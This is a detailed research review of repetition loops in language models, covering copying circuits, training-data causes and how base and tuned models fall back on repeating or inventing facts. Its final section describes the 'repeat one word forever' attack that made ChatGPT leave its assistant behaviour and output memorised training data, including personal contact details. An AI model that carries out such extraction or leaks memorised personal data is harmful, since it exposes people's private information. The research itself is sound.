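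Switching off the middle-layer neurons worked better. It reduced repetition and changed translation quality by less than one point on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, while switching off the last-layer neurons lowered it by up to 12 points. The middle-layer result suggests that unwanted repetition can be partly separated from wanted repetition. A complete separation may not be possible, because *Qwen-Scope* reports internal features that serve both.

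Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce it. The greater damage from removing both is consistent with this, but it would also be expected if the heads and neurons contributed independently. Measuring the neurons' activity while the heads are off would test the proposal more directly.

### Repetition features and the crowding-out claim

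One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands, each ideally with a single recognisable meaning. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to look for the source of repetition in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

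They first located the important layers with prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack", measuring how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most, roughly where Hiraoka and Inui had found repetition neurons. Then they turned up one feature at a time and scored the resulting text by how much of it consisted of words used more than once. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if it raised the score to 0.4 or above.

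| Questions asking for lists | Unchanged | Other features turned up | Repetition features turned up | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Yao and colleagues selected the features because they increased repetition, so the increase is partly built into the method. The reduction is better evidence, since they had not selected for it. The reduction was clear only on questions asking for lists, where there was more repetition to remove. On simple factual questions, Llama's score fell from 0.19 to 0.17.

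Many of the features that appeared in more than one set of questions concerned names, times or mathematics. A score based on reused words can't distinguish a loop from an answer that keeps mentioning the same person, so some of these features may represent a subject more than repetition. For example, amplifying an ordinary feature for political campaigns made the output return to the word "president".

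Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They argue that during a loop the induction heads dominate the output and shut out the other heads. Their "toxicity ratio" is the size of the induction heads' contribution to the output scores, divided by that size plus the size of the other heads' contribution. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, the ratio rose sharply over 512 tokens of repetition but stayed fairly low on two ordinary benchmarks.

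The ratio is correlational. The repetition test had a target of 512 repetitions, so one would expect copying heads to be active in it whether or not they cause unwanted loops. Wang and colleagues did intervene, by dividing the induction heads' output by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. They write that the model then followed repetition counts accurately up to 512, but their table gives 118.9 for the same test. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, saying it needed refining, and the crowding-out claim should carry little weight until someone tests it again.

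### The same loop reached in two ways

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, question whether one mechanism could explain every loop. They cut 16,000 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text, to their first 50 characters. Pythia-1.4B, a base model, continued each opening by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens, and in 82% of cases it fell into repeating a sequence of two or more tokens. On smaller samples of 1,000 openings, the rate was 98.9% for the 70-million-weight Pythia model and 83.1% for the 6.9-billion-weight one, so most of the decline with size had occurred by 1.4 billion weights.

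The researchers then built a second set of prompts by writing out each repeated sequence twice, without the original lead-in. One such prompt contained two copies of a passage about ruthenium complexes being better catalysts than iridium complexes. These prompts always set off the same loops. Each loop now had a natural prompt, in which the model had started repeating by itself, and a copied prompt, in which it only had to continue an existing repetition.

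The repeated text was identical, but the model assigned it different probabilities. After natural prompts, the model gave the loop's tokens a high probability from the first cycle. After copied prompts, the probability began much lower and rose sharply at about the second cycle. Both then levelled off near the same high value. Part of the early gap comes from how Mahaut and Franzon made the prompts. They selected natural prompts that led into a loop, whereas each copied prompt was a single copy of the repeated sequence, often starting mid-sentence, and lacked that advantage.

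Differences between attention heads are harder to explain this way. Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into token scores and checked whether the token that would continue the loop scored higher than the most likely token that would break it. For two heads, it did in both conditions. After natural prompts, these heads reached full strength only once the text contained two copies, which is also when a copying circuit would have a repeated pattern to continue.

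Other heads were specific to one condition. After natural prompts, most heads slightly promoted continuing the loop, and none strongly opposed it. After copied prompts, most heads had little effect either way, a few strongly promoted copying, and a few promoted breaking the loop. These opposing heads grew in number and strength with each cycle, but the loop continued.

The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. When the prompt already contained several copies, the copied version kept producing the same text even at high p. The natural version varied more and often moved from one repeated sequence to another.

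Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins with broad agreement among many heads and then, after two copies, sets off the copying circuit. This would also fit Hiraoka and Inui's finding that switching off repetition neurons prevents only a minority of loops. The evidence from individual heads is correlational, though, because Mahaut and Franzon measured what the heads' outputs favoured but didn't switch any heads off to see whether the loop would stop. In the smallest Pythia model, the same two heads contributed most in both conditions. They ran the largest model at reduced numerical precision and treat its results with more caution.

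Mahaut and Franzon's results cast doubt on crowding out as a general explanation. Many heads contribute to natural loops, and in copied loops the opposing heads become more active as the loop continues. There is good evidence that induction heads help sustain a loop, but the causes that start one are more varied.

### Is a copying circuit alien?

An induction head predicts that B will follow A because B followed A before. People make predictions this way too, and Olsson and colleagues named induction heads after inductive reasoning because this is a simple form of it. People also repeat themselves on purpose, in choruses, lists and legal documents.

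The same heads appear to take part in repetition that makes sense. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied statements that repeat an option without being redundant. In Llama-2-7B, the induction heads attended strongly to the repeated item in these statements but not in a control version. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that the heads aren't part of a separate process that takes over when the model fails.

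An induction head applies the copying rule differently from a person. It can match a token against thousands of earlier ones and works just as well on random strings as on sentences. The heads that opposed repetition in Pythia-1.4B may work a little like a person's reluctance to repeat a sentence, but the rest of the network outweighed them.

A copying circuit is evidence of an alien mechanism only in a modest sense, one that also applies to something as harmless as a word processor's search function. The circuit is also one of the better understood parts of these networks. It is not evidence of alien aims, because an induction head has no target state that it acts to bring about. It compares the current token with records of earlier ones and raises the score of whatever followed the match, whether that was part of a refusal, a recipe or a string of nonsense.

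The copying circuit is part of the predictor underneath the persona. It appears early in the training of base models, before post-training creates an Assistant, and in two-layer networks too small to sustain a character. Models trained on protein sequences, which have no speaker, also need to handle repeats. *Induction Meets Biology* studies how these models detect repeated segments and finds that the mechanism for approximate repeats also covers exact ones.

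A persona nevertheless depends on this kind of machinery. With the early chat prompts described above, the network learned how an assistant talks from sample conversations in its context. Keeping a user's name, a file format or a turn of phrase consistent over a long exchange also requires carrying earlier text forward. So the circuits that keep the Assistant consistent probably also help trap it in a loop. This is an inference, because the interventions here measured effects on labelling, translation and repetition, mostly in base models. A direct test would be to weaken a chat model's induction heads and check how much of the Assistant's character remains.

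## Whether loops come from the training text or from the network

Copying circuits explain how a loop keeps going, but not why training produces a network that copies so readily. The network may have learned to repeat because human writing is full of repetition. A loop would then be an exaggerated human habit, produced by a network that predicts text as it was trained to. If networks instead loop whatever text they learn from, the cause lies in the network itself and its mechanism would seem more alien, though neither explanation would be evidence of alien aims.

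Xu and colleagues' training text almost never repeated a sentence straight away, so supporters of the data explanation look for less obvious patterns.

### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame "the traits of our language itself". They simplify a language model to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table B gives the probability that each word follows each other word. Multiplying B by itself k times gives the probability of getting from one word to another in k steps, so the diagonal of the result holds each word's chance of returning to itself. A repetition needs the same circuit twice in a row. Adding up these double circuits over all lengths gives an average repetition probability:

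R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and ζn is the average number of different words that can follow a word. Under greedy decoding each word has one successor, so ζn is 1 and R can grow without limit. This makes sense because a chain with a finite vocabulary and one successor per word must either end or return to an earlier word, and then it repeats the same sequence forever.

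Fu and colleagues then derive an upper limit on R that rises when many words lead to the same word with high probability. They call the sum of these probabilities the word's inflow. If "involved", "interested" and "born" lead to "in" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, those three words alone give "in" an inflow of 2.4. Text that keeps returning to such a word has many chances to start a circuit.

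The proposed remedy merges high-inflow pairs into single tokens, so that "involved in" becomes one token. With temperature sampling alone, 41% of the text generated by a language model trained on Wikipedia was in repeated snippets. Adding the merged tokens reduced this to 29%.

The derivation has two weak points. First, a higher upper limit allows more repetition but doesn't prove that more occurs. Second, extending the derivation to real language models requires assuming that the probabilities at each step differ from the fixed table only by small random deviations that average zero. Self-reinforcement breaks this assumption, since each copy in the context pushes the probabilities in the same direction.

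### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the data explanation in *Repetition In Repetition Out* by varying the training text. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, and sorted the passages in each by repetitiveness, measured as the share of two-word sequences that duplicate an earlier one in the same passage. They split each sorted collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, trained a new GPT-2 on each part, and generated text by greedy decoding.

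Within each collection, networks trained on the more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text. This is strong evidence of a link, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because sorting by repetitiveness also changes the kind of text in each part. A repetitive passage may be a list or a technical description.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained the network on the full collections but blocked attention to a randomly chosen 60% of the repeated two-word sequences in each passage. The network still had to predict those words, but it couldn't retrieve them from elsewhere in the passage. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen words.

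| Duplicate two-word sequences | Wikipedia | Court opinions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Hiding repeated words worked far better than hiding random ones, but it also made the networks worse at predicting real text. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 21.98 to 28.26, compared with 23.50 for the control. This fits the earlier evidence that copying helps with ordinary prediction.

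Li and colleagues looked at where copying helps. In a sample of 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia, almost half were grammatical, about a quarter were related to the article's topic, and the rest were stock phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence made little difference to the grammatical pairs and stock phrases but clearly lowered the probability of topic words. For example, an article about a lobster species repeats its Latin name, and the network predicts the name by copying it.

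They also retested the inflow theory. Merging all high-inflow pairs, which made up 31.1% of the training words, reduced duplicates on Wikipedia from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that were also repeated within a passage, 8.1% of the words, reduced them nearly as much, to 43.6%. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised them to 52.4%. Inflow seems to matter mainly where it overlaps with repetition.

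The table supports a narrower claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that repetition in the training data is the fundamental cause. Ordinary networks produced 13 to 19 times as many repeated word pairs as the human text, so they were not just reproducing the rate in the text they learned from. Some of the excess comes from greedy decoding, since Holtzman and colleagues got close to human rates by sampling differently. Blocking attention to earlier copies stops the network from being trained to copy them but leaves the training text unchanged, so the same result would be expected if copying circuits caused the repetition.

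### Repetition that the data did not contain

Networks can also repeat themselves without learning to do so from examples. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks, such as adding each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list. At the start of training, the networks rarely gave the same output twice in a row. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of outputs matched the next one. The rate fell once the attention layer had learned which inputs mattered.

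In another task, the correct answers never contained the same number twice in a row. The network avoided immediate repeats, but early in training it still kept reusing only a few numbers. Gopalani and Hu found that transformers learn repetitive sequences unusually quickly, which probably explains the bias, though they leave open why it arises.

After a few training steps, the Pythia base models showed a similar bias, responding to many questions with only line breaks. This bias faded with further training, whereas a fully trained network loops on whole, well-formed sentences. The early bias shows that a transformer can become repetitive without repetitive data, but it doesn't establish that later loops have the same cause.

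### How repeated text builds and damages copying circuits

Training data can repeat words within a passage or contain many copies of the same document. These two kinds of repetition have opposite effects on copying.

Induction heads appear to form because of recurrence within a passage. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 two-layer networks on artificial text, varying how often a word recurred and how reliably the same word followed it again. When the same word followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often words recurred. At 30%, they formed even when only one token in ten was a recurrence. A network therefore learns to copy when earlier word pairs predict later ones well enough, as they often do in human writing.

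Training on repeated documents leads a network to memorise them. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained networks on mostly unique text plus a small set of repeated documents. When 10% of the training tokens came from such a set, repeated about 100 times, a network with 800 million weights performed almost as badly as one with 340 million.

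They explain the damage as a trade-off between memorising the repeated text and predicting everything else. The larger network has a loss of about 2.0 per token and one half its size about 2.2, while perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated tenth uses up half the network's effective size, the average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. That is slightly better than 2.0, so training favours memorising. The network can't memorise documents repeated only a few times, and a tiny set repeated thousands of times takes up little capacity, so the damage peaks in between. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed this peak with a newer network design in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). At the worst repeat count, their largest network did no better than one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation.

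Repeated training data impaired copying more than general performance. Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* written out 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most damaging number of repeats, networks performed on this test like networks a third of their size, although their general loss matched that of networks only 1.15 times smaller. The attention pattern that identifies induction heads also weakened disproportionately. In some two-layer networks, further copies of the paragraph stopped making it easier to predict, which means self-reinforcement had disappeared. Hernandez and colleagues didn't count loops in generated text, so it remains unknown whether these networks would loop less.

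The data and network explanations are therefore compatible. Copying helps a network predict human text, so training builds circuits that copy, and the same circuits act on the network's own output. The tendency to copy comes from human text, and only the failure to stop seems to have a mechanism unlike a human one.

### Same training text, different behaviour

If the training text alone determined whether and how a network loops, different networks trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga's census of 17 networks allows a rough check. In each run, a network repeatedly takes its last two tokens and adds the most likely next one. Some runs reach a token that the network then predicts forever, while others enter a longer cycle or continue without settling into a loop.

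Vera Zúñiga made 96 such runs per network and counted how many ended on a self-repeating token. A network is classed as a "funnel" if at least 30% of its runs end on a self-repeating token and at least 30% end on the same token. It is classed as "none" if no more than 10% end on a self-repeating token. All 17 networks kept their class when the runs were repeated from new random starts.

Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers trained on the Pile, and they fall into opposite classes.

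| Network | Commonest final token | Runs ending there | Runs ending on a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | line break | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Pythia 160M | line break | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Pythia 410M | line break | 45.3% | 45.8% |
| Pythia 1B | line break | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | "side" | 46.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | line break | 53.6% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | line break | 59.4% | 3.6% |

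Runs from the two larger GPT-Neo networks reach the line break more often than runs from most of the Pythia networks, but they almost never keep repeating it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where runs go, while something in the weights determines whether the destination repeats. The claim about the weights fits the table well, but the claim about the training text is doubtful, because other networks trained on the Pile ended most often at "time", "first" or "The".

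Another comparison used a Pythia network trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. It was still a funnel, with 42.7% of runs ending on a self-repeating token, compared with 45.8% for the network trained on the original Pile. This is limited evidence against the data explanation because the smaller collection ran out early, so the network was trained on nearly half of it a second time. The census also gave little support to the inflow theory. The most common final token had a higher inflow than most equally frequent tokens in only one of the 13 networks that allowed the comparison.

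Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that the census can't overturn Li and colleagues' results, because it compares finished networks, while they changed the training. Pythia and GPT-Neo also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and other choices, any of which could matter. Pythia is the only funnel family among those trained on the Pile. Most importantly, nobody has shown that funnels loop more in ordinary generated text, and the effect depends on giving the network almost no context. With a window of 16 tokens, four of six networks had no self-repeating tokens left.

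The census comes from one independent researcher, and similar tests have misled them before. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a sharp transition, located to three decimal places, that turned out after four months to be produced by the test and not by any language model. The author deserves credit for reporting the mistake, but it is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the census. For now, the census is a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence about why chat models loop.

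### Context and instruction training

The companion study, Vera Zúñiga's *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), tested how far the classes depend on the missing context by placing the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before every pair of tokens. In Falcon3-1B, the share of runs ending on a self-repeating token rose from 21% to 98%. In Qwen1.5-1.8B, it fell from 51% to zero, yet a different fragment from the same source raised it to 98%. In another network, it fell from 95% to zero when the network's own nine-token chat markers came first. Vera Zúñiga proposed five general rules to explain these shifts and withdrew each one after testing more networks or texts.

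Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a network to follow requests, had no such effect. In one matched pair of networks, it raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 60.5 points but left the class unchanged. This is only weak evidence that persona training leaves the predictor's deeper habits alone, because it comes from a single pair and a network can change a good deal without changing class. The comparison also used bare fragments without chat markers, so nothing in the context cued the Assistant persona.

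Tests on longer text suggest instead that the training text plays a part. Li and colleagues trained the base model Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and duplicate word pairs in its greedy output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. When they mixed in 50,000 Wikipedia sentences rewritten as instructions, the figure was 41.6%, and with those sentences alone it was 54.1%. All three versions learned from instructions and answers, so that format can't by itself explain the improvement. The Alpaca text was less repetitive, though it also differed in subject and style. Post-training can evidently make loops much rarer, but how much rarer depends on the text the Assistant learns from.

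## What base and instruction-tuned models do when they run out of facts

Li and colleagues found that instruction tuning on Alpaca made Llama 2 7B repeat itself less, but they measured only repetition, not what the model wrote instead. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison that counts both. They asked base and tuned models for more facts than the models knew, or more than exist, and sorted the answers into correct, repeated and invented ones.

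"From Loops to Oops" calls repetition and invention fallback behaviours, which a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. It places a third, patterned filler, between the two. Filler either keeps a fixed form while changing details, as in a list of web addresses that differ by one letter, or rewords earlier statements.

### Lists with more lines than answers

The main test has 95 trivia questions with at most 15 right answers each (an appendix gives the limit as 10). Every prompt is worded as if there were 25. One reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", and the next line begins with "1." The rings have five colours, so a model that fills all 25 lines must repeat itself or give wrong answers at least twenty times. An answer is scored as correct or invented the first time it appears, and as a repeat after that.

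For a second set, Ivgi and colleagues took 100 questions, such as which manga a certain artist drew, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that the questions had no right answer.

The researchers tested the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families of open models. Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same way. Pythia and OLMo also have saved copies from different points in training. For Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo, the researchers compared the base models with the developers' own tuned versions. For Pythia, they used Dolly, another company's tuned version. Most tests used greedy decoding, which encourages loops, but the trends were the same when they sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

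### From repetition to invention

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, more invented answers and fewer repeats. On questions about fictitious people, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints gave more correct answers and more made-up ones.

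Instruction tuning pushed models in the same direction, modestly in Dolly and much more in OLMo and Llama, which had more extensive tuning. The exception was Llama 3 70B. Its tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer answers of every kind. Among the answers it did give, the share of inventions was only slightly higher than the base model's 48%.

The evidence for patterned filler's place in the order is weaker. Ivgi and colleagues found filler hard to count, so their comparisons of model size, training and tuning cover only repetition and invention. They put filler in the middle because of the way long texts deteriorate.

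The false number in the prompts can't be the main cause of the shift from repeats to inventions. It could have some effect, since a list introduced as 25 planets probably has 25 entries, and a good predictor should fill them all even if it has learned that there are only eight planets. But when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number, repeats still fell from 16.4 per list in the smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in the larger ones, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

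Prompting models to stop when they ran out of facts had mixed results. When the prompt began with three example lists that ended where the facts ended, the Llama base models often changed the subject instead of inventing answers, but Pythia and OLMo still invented more than seven answers per list on average. When told to give only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all the tuned models invented more than they had without that instruction.

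Changing the decoding rule mostly replaced repeated answers with invented ones. As the temperature rose, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, invented more and gave fewer correct answers, since random sampling sometimes skips a correct answer that greedy decoding would choose. Raising p in top-p sampling had much the same effect. Top-p had brought GPT-2's loops down to the human rate, but on a factual list, avoiding a repeat doesn't give the model another correct answer.

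### The reverse order within one answer

Within a single long answer, the order is reversed. One model, asked for 25 planets, listed the eight real ones and then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. Astronomers once counted all five as planets, so these were near misses. The remaining twelve lines repeated the four asteroids in varying order. The model then repeated the prompt and started the list again from Mercury.

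Ivgi and colleagues tested this order in 14 base models by comparing each list with random shufflings of it. The real lists followed the order far more closely than expected by chance (p below 10⁻⁸ in every test). The scoring guarantees part of this, because an answer can't count as a repeat until it has appeared once. But correct answers also usually came before invented ones, which the scoring doesn't require.

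Biographies deteriorated more gradually. Llama 3 8B, writing about the actress Elsa Pataky, began with real films and then gave her invented parents. It then restated her credits in new words and finally repeated earlier sentences exactly. The researchers measured this decline by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia biographies of up to 512 tokens typically score 0.7 to 0.8. The weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and Llama 3 8B showed a similar decline.

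Some base models also stopped writing the list and began a different kind of document. After alternating between gallium and germanium in a list of halogens, one model continued with installation instructions for a software project about the periodic table. The researchers searched the outputs for passages recited from the training data and found only short stock phrases.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

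The models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies test parts of the order in newer models, but none repeats the whole comparison.

The closest to a replication is *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, which tested four instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models on long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 entries right, ending with Virgo, and then wrote "Volans" on each of the remaining 41 lines. Virgo and Volans both come near the end of the alphabet, so the model had probably skipped many constellations and reached the end of its list with lines still to fill. With reasoning switched off, this model looped on that prompt in seven of eight runs.

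Without reasoning, larger models generally looped less, as expected. Across eight different lists, the four models looped in 7, 8, 4 and 1 of 64 runs, from smallest to largest. But with reasoning switched on, the largest model looped most.

List length alone doesn't explain these loops. The models looped in 46 of 256 runs on reworded versions of prompts already known to cause trouble. They never looped in 128 runs on the US states and the chemical elements, although the list of elements is longer than the list of constellations. Editing a few of a model's internal components removed many loops, but in three of the four models it left the share of correct entries almost unchanged.

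*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the largest recent test of invention. Jung and Gonen made 62,411 names of things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names, then questioned 23 instruction-tuned models about them. An answer counts as an invention unless the model declines or expresses doubt. For example, Gemma 3 12B placed a non-existent "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. The table shows how often some of the models invented answers about made-up events, works and places.

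| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.6% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 27.7% |

The Llama figures fit the 2024 result, although the two models are from different releases. Qwen3 doesn't fit as well, since its rate of invented answers falls with size up to 14 billion parameters and rises again at 32 billion. Jung and Gonen didn't count repeats. Their models were also free to decline, so a low rate of invention can reflect caution more than knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B declined unusually often when asked about real things.

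Newer models also respond in ways that the 2024 order leaves out. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes 17 models asked to write code using things that don't exist. The two oldest models warned that something was wrong in only 4% of their inventions, compared with 29% for the three models that invented least.

Post-training can also encourage models to invent facts. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers the question correctly, the reward reinforces the whole text, including the false statement. In multiple-choice tests, six models chose the rewarded falsehoods more often after training, by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods from questions outside the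 training set. They also declined to answer questions about the rewarded falsehoods less often.

### Two readings of the order

One reading is that post-training changes when a model fails but leaves the base model's behaviour available underneath. The other is that any limited text producer repeats itself when it has nothing to add, so repetition reveals little about how a persona relates to its network.

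The Pythia results favour the second reading, because greater size and longer training reduce repetition without any post-training. Tuning may just be another way of making a model more capable. The constellation list doesn't settle the matter, because both readings predict that a tuned model will start repeating when its facts run out.

But models also repeat themselves when they don't seem to be short of facts. For example, the loops that Mahaut and Franzon got from ordinary text openings began with high token probabilities. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that once a model has settled on a fallback, it may give the fallback's tokens high probabilities even if it is uncertain internally. If so, token probabilities can't show whether a lack of knowledge caused the loop. A model that runs out of facts can also stop, as the tuned Llama 3 70B often did. Base models repeat themselves partly because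 they seldom end a text early.

The best evidence for the first reading comes from inside the networks. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to find a feature that is active when a name is unfamiliar, such as that of a made-up basketball player. In the tuned chat model, turning this feature up caused refusals on almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and removing it made refusals much rarer. The base model could already detect missing knowledge, and tuning seems to have connected that signal to a new response.

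*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. Tuning cuts this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in one case from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The study suggests that tuning steers models towards narrow paths that the base model already contained. Neither study looked at repetition loops, so both support the first reading only indirectly.

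Tuning sometimes makes repetition worse, so the evidence doesn't all fit a simple progression from repetition to invention. On the LoopBench tasks, Duan and colleagues found loops in 15.6% of outputs from the base Gemma-2-27B model and 25.0% from its tuned version. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows mathematically why reinforcement learning can increase repetition. The chance that two independent answers match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers, and narrowing the range of likely answers tends to raise it.

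Developers still treat loops as a separate problem after instruction tuning. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports an added training stage that uses Liquid AI's method to remove them. Users of leading models still encounter loops, and *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the programming tool Cursor.

The first reading therefore holds in a modest form. Post-training changes which fallback a model uses and how often, but it doesn't reliably remove the older ones. It is less certain whether tuned models loop through the same circuits as their base versions, since Ivgi and colleagues tested the order of fallbacks within an answer only in base models. A direct test would be to give both versions the same lists, find the components that sustain the base model's loops, and switch off the same components in the tuned model.

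## ChatGPT asked to repeat one word without end

The networks described so far kept repeating themselves when they should have stopped, but ChatGPT has also stopped repeating when it was asked to continue. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked it to keep repeating one word. It did so for a while, sometimes several hundred times, and then switched to unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some of it copied the network's training data word for word.

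### What the model produced

OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model in these tests. Nasr and colleagues therefore compared the model's output with nine terabytes of web text and counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, code, legal boilerplate and private contact details. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they tested for it.

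Without the repetition, ChatGPT had seemed almost free of memorised text. When the researchers prompted it with random snippets from the web, only 0.02% of its tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations. Repetition raised ChatGPT's rate about 150-fold. In the strongest setting, copied passages made up over 5% of the output, according to the team's companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

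These figures are probably too low, because the collection can't have held everything OpenAI used. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, whereas automatic matching had found 70. The other 344 may have been new text or text the search engine missed.

Post-training had hidden the memorised text without erasing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages and gave the beginning of each to the chat model and the Instruct model. The chat model correctly completed 3.5% of the passages and the Instruct model 75%. The two models probably had different post-training, so the passages they share most likely come from the earlier training on web text.

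The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and published their findings on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. They thank OpenAI for working with them on mitigation. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reports that ChatGPT soon began flagging such requests as violations of its terms. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* quotes a warning that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service". The article notes that the terms prohibited automated data extraction but not, explicitly, repetition.

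Blocking the request does not fix the underlying problem. The companion post distinguishes an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Here the vulnerability is that the model has memorised text and can stop behaving like a chat assistant. Other inputs might also make it stop. A revised version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment.

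### How the first token becomes an attention sink

Developers join many documents into one training sequence, with markers between them, and the network learns to disregard whatever comes before a marker. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one word acts like such a marker. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, they found that the internal vectors of a repeated token came to resemble those of the marker that opens a text. Yona and colleagues then traced this resemblance to the circuit that creates attention sinks.

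A head's attention shares must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its attention somewhere. In many networks most of it goes to the first token, which passes on very little information. In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues found that this sink forms as follows:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one, but they can only look backwards. The first token has nothing before it, so it attends entirely to itself and leaves the layer carrying only its own information.
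2. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to this mark and add very large values to the vector at that position.
3. Heads in later layers give the enlarged vector a large share of their attention.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain how a network can tell a token that has attended only to itself from one that has mixed in others. An average of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, because they partly cancel. Suppose every vector has length 1 and the same cosine similarity a to a common direction, and a head gives token i the share pᵢ. The expected squared length of the result is then

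a² + (1 − a²) Σ pᵢ²

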